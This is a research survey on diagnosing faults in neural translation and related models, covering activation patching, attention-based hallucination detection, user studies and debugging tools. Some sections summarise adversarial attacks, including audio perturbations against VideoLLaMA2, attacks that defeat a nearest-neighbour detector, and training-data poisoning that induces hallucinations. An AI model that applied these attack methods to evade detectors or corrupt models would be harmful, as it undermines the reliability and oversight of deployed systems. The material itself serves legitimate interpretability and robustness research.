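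She can also copy the state for *dnukel* into the clean run. If *loud* then becomes the most probable word, this one state is enough to cause the error. But neither test shows why the encoder gives *dnukel* such a state. That depends on the encoder's parameters and the training that set them, which are the same in both runs.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting the input mildly through symmetric token replacement, which swaps a word for a similar one. Its experiments on decoder-only models provide tentative evidence that some other corruptions make a model behave differently than it does on normal text, which may make conclusions from patching unreliable. An attacker's edit, such as an odd misspelling, may have the same effect, and an analyst studying the attack cannot replace it with a milder one.

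### Sources of different lengths

Restoring one state at a time assumes that each position in the attacked source corresponds to one in the clean source. Many models split rare words into pieces, so *dunkel* might be one token while *dnukel* is split into *d*, *nu* and *kel*. The clean run then has three encoder states and three attention weights, while the attacked run has five of each.

Each simple workaround has a drawback. If the analyst puts the clean state for *dunkel* at one of the three positions, she still has to handle the other two, and hiding them from the decoder is another edit. If she copies it to all three, the softmax counts it three times, which in the earlier example would raise the total weight on *dunkel* from 0.84 to 0.94. Restoring all the encoder states would avoid the problem but wouldn't show which of them caused the error.

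An inserted token moves every later word one place to the right. The analyst can still pair these words with their counterparts, but a Transformer's states also contain information about position, so the position information in a copied state will be off by one.

A failed attack of the same length makes a better comparison. If the successful attack inserted a token, she can insert a harmless token at the same place instead. For *dnukel*, she can look for a harmless misspelling that also splits into three pieces. Every position then has a counterpart, and both runs contain an attack, but only one attack worked.

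The outputs may also differ in length. After the first wrong word, the fifth token of one translation may correspond to the seventh of the other, or to none. Forcing the same prefix in both runs solves this, but the analyst can then no longer see how the model continues after its own mistake.

### Signs of a hallucination

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues examined what happens inside translation models when a small edit to the source makes them hallucinate (*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, 2023). They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English-Chinese Transformer and deleted random letters, capitalised random words or inserted a token at the start. They kept the cases in which the edit turned a reasonable translation into one that shared almost no words with it. This produced 2,200 pairs, including 623 from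 misspellings and 1,307 from insertions. In one, a misspelt sentence about delegates of the group Republicans Abroad became a Chinese notice about an administrator's right to delete comments.

For each pair, Xu and colleagues used the method of Voita and colleagues to divide every prediction into shares for the source tokens and the prefix. The source's share was slightly higher in hallucinations, by about 0.1, although they had expected it to be lower, as it was when Voita and colleagues forced unrelated prefixes on the model. Xu and colleagues suggest that forcing a random prefix does not reproduce what happens when the model itself writes a hallucination. A normal source share therefore does not rule out a hallucination.

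Two other patterns did distinguish the hallucinations. The model drew on fewer source tokens, and it kept drawing on the same ones from word to word. The similarity between source shares in neighbouring stretches of the output, which measures the second pattern, was higher in hallucinated translations by 3.2 standard deviations if the text was repetitive and 2.2 if it was not. When measured with attention weights instead, repetitive hallucinations were more static than the original translations, but non-repetitive ones were less static.

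These patterns do not show where the harmful edit is, because the model relied too heavily on the beginning of the source even when the misspellings were scattered at random. The evidence on concentration is also mixed. Tang and colleagues found source contributions more evenly spread in hallucinated translations, though they used other language pairs and measured contributions differently.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small classifier on about 1,000 of these artificial examples and tested it on natural hallucinations that human annotators had identified. Given a random hallucination and a random other translation, the classifier scored the hallucination higher 91.4% of the time for German-English and 96.5% for English-Chinese. A version based on attention reached about 70% for both. In a more realistic test on 10,000 news sentences, 45% of the 20 translations the classifier ranked most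 suspicious were hallucinations.

The transfer from artificial to natural cases suggests that the two share something inside the model. But the edits were random, and a program that searches for harmful edits might find some that work differently. The classifier also missed a hallucination in which the model mistranslated a long stretch of rare words without the usual static pattern.

### Attention that hardly moves

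Attention takes much less computation than contribution shares, so researchers have also looked for warning signs in it. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested several on ordinary German-English translations. Professional translators labelled 3,415 outputs, most of which at least one detection method had ranked as suspicious. Nearly all the translations flagged for heavy attention to the source's end-of-sentence token were correct. The average log-probability per token worked best among the methods that needed no reference translation. Xu and colleagues, however, found that log-probability did no better than chance in their tests. Correct translations with rare words could score low, while hallucinations made of common words could score high.

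Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, returned to the annotated German-English data and looked at how attention changes over time. They measured the distance between the attention distributions $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ at successive output steps as the least work needed to turn one into the other:

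$$W_1(\pi_t, \pi_{t+1}) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} |i - j|\, \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of attention moved from source position $i$ to position $j$. The average shift was 0.082 in hallucinated translations and 0.124 in correct ones. In correct translations, attention moved around the source during roughly the first quarter of the output and then became more concentrated. In hallucinated ones, it was concentrated and nearly static from the first step. (Their description of the method calls evenly spread attention the warning sign, but their results show the opposite.)

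Guerreiro and colleagues' best measure checks whether the same source position receives the most attention at every step. It ranked a fully detached translation above a correct one 95.7% of the time. The rate fell to 67.2% for translations that kept some connection to the source and to about 51%, close to chance, for repetitive ones. They had picked some of the examples because attention looked abnormal, so these rates may not apply to translations in general.

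The team also tried an attention-based detector on summaries, and it classified 57% of them correctly after adjusting for the unequal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, compared with 50% for guessing. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a summariser can attend to the right passage and still misrepresent it. Similarly, in the *dnukel* example, the decoder attends to the right word but receives the wrong information from it, so an analyst who checked only the attention would find almost nothing wrong.

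### Does the attention cause the failure?

Static attention could cause a hallucination by keeping most of the source from the decoder. It could also result from the hallucination, if the decoder is already committed to other text and no longer needs new information from the source. The static attention starts at the first decoding step, so a long stretch of wrong output cannot have caused it. But the altered encoder states might cause both the static attention and the wrong words.

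An attention edit would help decide between these explanations. The analyst could put the clean run's attention into the hallucinating run at every step and see whether the correct translation returns. She could also freeze the attention in a clean run. Moradi and colleagues have shown that wrong attention changes most content words, but changing a word is a much smaller failure than producing a sentence on another subject.

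Attacks provide some indirect evidence. Zeng and Xiong used a model's attention to decide which source words to replace, favouring those that received the most attention as the model chose its first output word. On English-Chinese, this lowered BLEU to 17.4, compared with 19.2 for random positions and 22.2 for positions chosen by gradient size. So the attention contained some information about where an edit would harm the translation.

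But Zeng and Xiong also found that edits near the start of a sentence did more harm, since they affect the first output words and every later word depends on those. In these language pairs, attention from the first output word goes mainly to the start of the source, so choosing early positions without looking at the attention might have worked just as well, but they did not test that.

In a more direct comparison, the attacker tries to disrupt one part of the model at a time. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about videos with sound, by adding a small disturbance to the audio. They optimised the disturbance for six goals. For one set of questions, the table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

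| Goal of the disturbance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% |
| Draw attention to the audio | 56.2% |
| Draw attention away from the video | 18.7% |
| Randomise the attention | 17.2% |
| Change the hidden states across layers | 15.1% |
| Lower the probability of the right answer | 10.3% |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that the audio encoder is a critical weak point. This fits the invented example, in which restoring an encoder state helped far more than restoring attention. But the goal in the last row, lowering the probability of the right answer, worked worst even though it is the closest of the six to what the attacker wants. The success rates therefore also depend on how easily the optimisation reaches each goal, and the encoder's output may simply be the easiest target. Disturbing the encoder also changes the later attention and hidden states,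 so the table does not show which of those changes led to the wrong answer. VideoLLaMA2 is a language model with encoders attached, so translation models may have different weak points.

### Can neighbours expose an attack?

If an attack pushes an encoder state towards the wrong word, the state's nearest neighbours should change too. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses this idea to defend image classifiers. At each layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose internal vectors are closest to that of the new image. It then counts the neighbours, across all layers, that belong to a class other than the predicted one. The *credibility* of the prediction is the share of held-out images with at least as many such neighbours. For example, if 60 of the 300 neighbours from four layers belong to other classes, and 5% of held-out images have 60 or more, the credibility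 is 0.05.

Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbours of an attacked image mostly belonged to the right class in the early layers, but more of them belonged to the wrong class in later layers. Against one strong attack on handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 0.7% of the images correctly and their method 94.4%. Against another, their method classified only 16.8% correctly, though most of its wrong predictions had low credibility.

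Neither attack took the neighbours into account. Papernot and McDaniel also tried one that did, by making an image's first-layer vector resemble that of an image from another class. They reported that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, then broke the defence with a better attack, which aimed at many neighbours in all the layers at once. Gradient methods do not work easily with a strict cut-off between the 75th and 76th neighbour, so Sitawarin and Wagner replaced it with a smooth curve. Limited to small changes in each pixel, their attack cut accuracy on digits from 98.8% to 17.4%, while the earlier neighbour-based attack only reduced it to 88.9%. They did not try to make their images look credible, but 28% of the successful attacks still passed a filter that rejected every image with a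 credibility below 0.1. That share rose to 43% when they allowed larger changes. The filter also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%.

*AdvKnn* (2019) describes another attack on the same defence, and *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) reports that the defence was also weak on colour photographs, especially in deeper layers. The 2021 paper combines neighbours with training on attacked images. The original method therefore failed as a detector against attackers who knew about it.

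The neighbours may still help an analyst. In an example from Sitawarin and Wagner, an attack beat the defence and made the classifier read a six as a five, but the neighbours changed visibly between layers. They were still mostly sixes in the first layer and nearly all fives in the last. An analyst could look for the same change in a translation model by listing the neighbours of *dnukel* at each encoder layer. Unlike the training images, the words have no class labels, so she would have to decide for herself which ones count as right. Her task is still easier than the defender's, because many attackers will not have optimised their input against her neighbour search.

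### Rare sentences learned by heart

Attention and patching can show how an error develops during one run, but some of the cause may lie in training. Raunak and colleagues propose that small edits are most likely to cause hallucinations in sentences the model has memorised. They trained a set of German-English Transformers on random subsets of the data and calculated how much each sentence pair depended on being included:

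$$\text{mem}(i) = \bar M_{\text{with } i} - \bar M_{\text{without } i}$$

The first term is the average translation quality for sentence $i$ among models trained on it, and the second is the average among models that were not. The difference is large if a model can translate the sentence only after training on it, which is typical of rare kinds of sentence.

They took the 100 sentences with the highest values and 100 random others, and tried inserting each of 30 common words at the start. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, compared with one of the random sentences. The contrast depends on how they measured translation quality. Those counts are for chrF, and they changed to 42 and 2 with BLEU, and to only 8 and 4 with exact matches to the reference.

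Raunak and colleagues found that attention was more concentrated for memorised sentences than for random ones, with an average entropy of 1.85 compared with 2.70. These averages cover every sentence in each set, and about half of the memorised sentences never produced a hallucination. The concentrated attention may therefore be a sign that the model has memorised the sentence, rather than the cause of the failed translation. An analyst who saw only the attacked run could not tell which.

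This experiment used only sentences from the training data, so it does not show that memorisation explains attacks on new sentences. A new sentence might resemble a memorised one closely enough to be vulnerable in the same way, but someone would have to test that.

For natural hallucinations, the same team changed the training data directly, adding about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 good ones. In one version, they paired each of 21 English sentences with many unrelated German ones. The resulting model then translated 21 German sentences it had never seen, and about 38% of its outputs were exact copies of sentences from the training data. In another version, they paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated translations, and the model gave repetitive output for 76% of the German sentences. Scores on the ordinary test set hardly changed, so a developer would not have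 noticed the fault there.

Neighbour lists might reveal causes of this kind. If the decoder states in a hallucination all have neighbours from one training sentence, and the output follows that sentence, the analyst has good reason to suspect it. But the small sample that Seq2Seq-Vis stores is unlikely to contain a particular rare sentence, so she would have to index the whole training set. To confirm the cause, she would still have to retrain the model without the suspected examples.

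### The missing experiment

No published study appears to run the whole procedure on adversarial inputs to a sequence-to-sequence model. Maghsoudi and Mishra used the closest method, copying states in both directions between paired recordings, but their pairs were spoken and imagined sentences. Hussain and colleagues mention SPIRIT, a defence for speech models that uses activation patching to counter attacks and, according to them, trades some of the model's usefulness for robustness. But a defence can work even if nobody knows which part of the model the attack exploited.

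Xu and colleagues have released their data, code and translation models, which provide much of the material for such a study. Researchers could take the 2,200 pairs, add harmless edits of the same kind, and restore the clean attention or the clean encoder states in each hallucinating run. If restoring the attention brought back the correct translation in most cases, static attention would be a likely cause. If that rarely worked but restoring the encoder states near the edit did, the static attention would be mainly a result of damage in the encoder.

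## Do these tools help people find and repair faults?

Most of the diagnoses so far come from researchers using their own tools. Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a tool needs to know whether users like it, whether it helps them find faults faster or more accurately, and whether their repairs also work on other inputs. A translator may like a tool that slows her down, and forcing *dark* into one translation doesn't change how the model translates *dunkel* in the next sentence.

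There is little evidence on any of these points for Seq2Seq-Vis. Two months after its release, Strobelt and colleagues counted more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub. These numbers show interest, but people can star a project without running it. The team also presented use cases, such as the one about *dunkel*, but left the evaluation of feedback from real users to future work. They report no controlled study comparing people who look for faults with the tool to people who look without it.

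### What users thought of NMTVis

*Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2021) describes NMTVis, a tool mainly for translators rather than developers. A user uploads a document, the model translates it, and the tool lists all the sentences with several estimates of their quality. The user can open a suspicious sentence to see its beam-search tree and its attention weights, which are drawn as lines and can't be edited. If she chooses another word in the tree or types her own, beam search continues from the corrected prefix. She can then train the model further on her corrections and have it translate the remaining sentences again.

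The attention lines can reveal omissions that are hard to notice in the translation. In one example, a Transformer left out *zweisprachigen* ("bilingual"). The English sentence was still fluent, but the German word had received almost no attention.

Kuznecov (2018) tested an early version with users for his master's thesis, *A Visual Analytics Approach for Explainability of Deep Neural Networks*. Fifteen people took part online, 11 of them researchers or students at the University of Stuttgart, where he developed the tool. They worked on the English translation of a 92-sentence German Wikipedia article about autonomous driving. They looked for bad translations, explored alternatives and made corrections for as long as they liked, then answered a questionnaire with seven-point scales.

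On average, users rated the effectiveness of the quality estimates at 5.9 and of the beam-search tree at 5.8. Their preference for NMTVis over a text-based system averaged 5.8 for documents of more than 100 sentences and 4.5 for those under 20. Ratings varied most for the tree's ease of use, ranging from 1 to 7 with an average of 5.0. Users complained that long sentences did not fit on the screen, that the tool responded slowly and that they could not delete individual words.

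Munz and colleagues report similar ratings from 11 participants, who appear to be the Stuttgart members of the same group. The two publications therefore should not count as separate studies.

These results show that a small group of mostly technical users liked the tool. The participants did not repeat the task in a text-based system, so they were comparing NMTVis with their memory or idea of one. The results include no working times or counts of errors found. Munz and colleagues say that a comparison with manual translation still needs to be done, and an extended paper, *Visualization-based improvement of neural machine translation* (2022), calls the user study preliminary.

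*QE4PE* (2025) is a stronger test of a translation aid. In it, 42 professionals corrected machine translations under four ways of highlighting possible errors. The interface logged their edits to measure effort and productivity, and annotators assessed some of the translations before and after correction. Neither NMTVis nor Seq2Seq-Vis appears to have been tested this way.

### Finding the bad sentences

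NMTVis's main quality estimate, called *confidence*, comes from work by Matīss Rikters and colleagues. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (Rikters, 2018) describes a tool that reads attention weights saved by any of five translation toolkits, sorts the translations by confidence and can compare two systems side by side. Because the tool works on saved weights, users cannot edit anything and rerun the model.

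Confidence is high when attention forms a tidy pattern. One part of the score penalises source words whose attention, added up over the whole translation, is far from 1:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\!\Big(1 + \big(1 - \textstyle\sum_t \alpha_{ti}\big)^2\Big)$$

A word with a total of 1 adds nothing to the sum. A word that the model ignored, or one with a total of 2, adds about 0.69. Other parts of the score penalise attention spread over many words.

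An early version of the confidence score was 95% for an English sentence about the Kepler telescope that the model had copied instead of translating into Latvian. The score was high because copying produces a neat one-to-one attention pattern. Rikters added a penalty for overlap between source and output, which lowered the score to 25%. He advises developers who find such copies to look for training pairs with identical source and target. He illustrates the tool with examples but reports no test with users.

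Kuznecov used a program to measure how well low confidence indicates a bad translation. He translated 1,000 German medical sentences and classed 179 translations as bad because they differed most from the reference translations, character by character. The 7.5% of sentences with the lowest confidence contained a quarter of the bad translations, and the lowest 21.2% contained half.

About 45 of the first 75 sentences on the list (60%) were therefore bad translations, compared with 18% in the whole document. The advantage over a random order shrinks further down the list. Finding three quarters of the bad translations meant going through just over half the document.

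This is good evidence that sorting can save reading time, but a person still has to recognise the error in each sentence. Kuznecov also used a recurrent model with one attention distribution per output word, so the figures may differ for a Transformer. Munz and colleagues had to choose which of a Transformer's attention weights to use. Averaging over all layers linked almost every source word to every target word, so they used only the second-last decoder layer.

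### Do corrections carry over to other sentences?

In a case study by Munz and colleagues, a German article on machine translation contained the abbreviation *MÜ* 29 times, and the model never translated it correctly as *MT*. After they corrected fewer than five of these translations and trained the model further, it translated all or almost all occurrences correctly. This worked for both the LSTM and the Transformer. The repair carried over to other sentences, but only for the same word in the same document.

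Kuznecov ran a harder test. He trained the model on the reference translations of his 1,000 medical sentences, one at a time, as if a user had corrected them. After each one, he measured BLEU on 500 other medical sentences. He repeated the experiment with the training sentences in different orders:

| Order of the corrections | Largest gain in BLEU |
|---|---|
| Sentences with the most specialist terms first | 2.12 |
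| Random | 1.52 |
| Lowest confidence first | 1.06 |

Starting with the lowest-confidence sentences is a good way to find bad translations, but here it improved the model less than a random order did. A translator who wants to correct one document and a developer who wants to improve the model may therefore need to start with different sentences. The differences are small, though, and each figure is the peak of a fluctuating curve.

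A few corrections could also lower translation quality. After the first 20 low-confidence sentences were corrected, BLEU had fallen by 0.34, and it began to rise steadily only after about 50. The model learned to translate *Dysplasie* and *Gens*, which occurred seven and five times in the corrected sentences, but not *epiphysäre* or *rezessives*, which occurred twice and once.

Kuznecov tested the model only on medical text, so he would not have noticed if it had become worse at translating other subjects. The extended paper concludes that NMTVis can reduce the effort of correcting translations, but its experiments were computer-based and did not measure how much work a person does. The gains also came from training the model further on corrected sentences, which a translator could have typed into an ordinary text box, so they are evidence that further training helps but not that the tree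 or the attention lines do.

### Can people detect a planted fault?

The best controlled tests of fault-finding use image classifiers. Researchers plant a fault in a model, so they know whether a participant has judged it correctly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps of the pixels that mattered most, then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

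A model that relied on the background of the pictures received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 for the three kinds of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants said the heat maps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the faulty model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. Every participant saw heat maps, so the study does not show how much the maps helped.

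In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the same research group (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison without explanations. The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers planted *spurious signals*, such as a text tag or a striped pattern that appeared only with one class. They warned one group of participants about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

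| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user names in advance, such as stripes. They were the only explanations that led participants to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective when people did not know what to look for.

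The ratings suggest that the explanations helped slightly. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations made people less sure of the model without convincing them that it was faulty.

The group that saw influential training examples rated every model 3. This is a concern for anyone who relies on neighbour lists, although tests by Hanawa and colleagues showed that the two kinds of list differ. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study of image tasks in which heat maps were no more effective than nearest training examples.

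Heat maps also produced false alarms. For hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the team compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. With one method, the similarity was 0.81 for a model that relied on the tag and still 0.61 for one that did not. Attention lines can mislead an analyst in the same way.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people classified the sentiment of texts with a model's help, and also finds limited benefits. Nearly all types of explanation gave people little useful information beyond what they could already work out themselves. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they are missing. However, the experiment was about making decisions with a model rather than finding its faults.

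### Looking compared with editing

These tests may not apply to interactive debugging, because participants could look at explanations but could not change an input and rerun the model.

Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of edit to check their planted faults. They added the spurious signal to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the model switched to the associated class. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal. Participants who suspected the tag could have tested their suspicion directly if they had been able to make the same edit.

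But the researchers knew which signal to add. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's translation experiment, removing *however* exposes the planted fault, but an analyst has to think of removing it first. Editing therefore helps most with checking a suspicion, and the participants who received no warning also had to form one. An automated method that tries many edits, such as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's, can help an analyst form a suspicion.

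*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied how people used and perceived interactive explanations of a model that identifies birds. The interactive features helped them find the information they wanted quickly and explore the model beyond the immediate task. The study does not show whether these features would help people find more faults.

Researchers could test this directly by planting different faults in several translation models. They could randomly assign developers to see only the translations, a fixed display of the model's internals, or the same display with the ability to edit it. They could then compare how many developers identified the fault, how long they took, and whether their repairs worked on new sentences.

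### Software for current models

Seq2Seq-Vis depends on OpenNMT, and its users requested support for other frameworks more than any other feature. Munz, Väth and colleagues (2022) released an extended version of *NMTVis* that adds views and scripts for computer-based evaluation and supports the team's own LSTM and Transformer models. To probe a newer model such as T5Gemma 2 or Whisper, a practitioner would probably write a short program with a general-purpose library.

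NNsight, an open-source Python library, lets a user read and replace values inside a PyTorch model while it runs, such as encoder states, decoder states and cross-attention outputs. Inseq, also open-source, estimates how much each source or prefix token contributed to a prediction, so it is more useful for choosing an edit than for making one. It can also analyse a target text supplied by the user. Both libraries depend on other software that changes often, so a developer should check that the current release works with the chosen model.

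Many models now use fast attention routines that calculate the weighted average without storing the weights, so users of these models have to switch to a slower routine before they can edit the weights. The decoder also usually calculates the cross-attention keys and values once per sentence and reuses them, so changing an encoder state halfway through a translation has no effect unless the program recalculates the keys and values.

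A simple check is to replace a value with an exact copy of itself, which should leave all the output probabilities unchanged. If replacing it with a very different value also changes none of them, the edit has probably not reached the calculation.

The possible edits also depend on how the user can access the model:

| Access | Source edits | Prefix edits | Attention and hidden-state edits |
|---|---|---|---|
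| A service that takes a source text and returns an output | Yes | No | No |
| A service that also accepts the beginning of the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| A downloaded model that the user runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a provider hosts the model, users can change only what the interface accepts. Some language-model services let users supply the first words of an answer, but a typical translation service accepts only the source text. Asking for a particular first word in the instructions differs from prefix decoding because it changes the model's input. If the service does not return token probabilities, users can see whether a word changed but not how close it came to changing.

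Providers could let users edit a model's internal states. NNsight can send such edits to a remote research server that hosts open models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) predicts that auditors who can probe a network directly will be much better at finding rare but serious errors than auditors who can only test its behaviour. To test that prediction, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same faulty model and let only one group edit its internal states.
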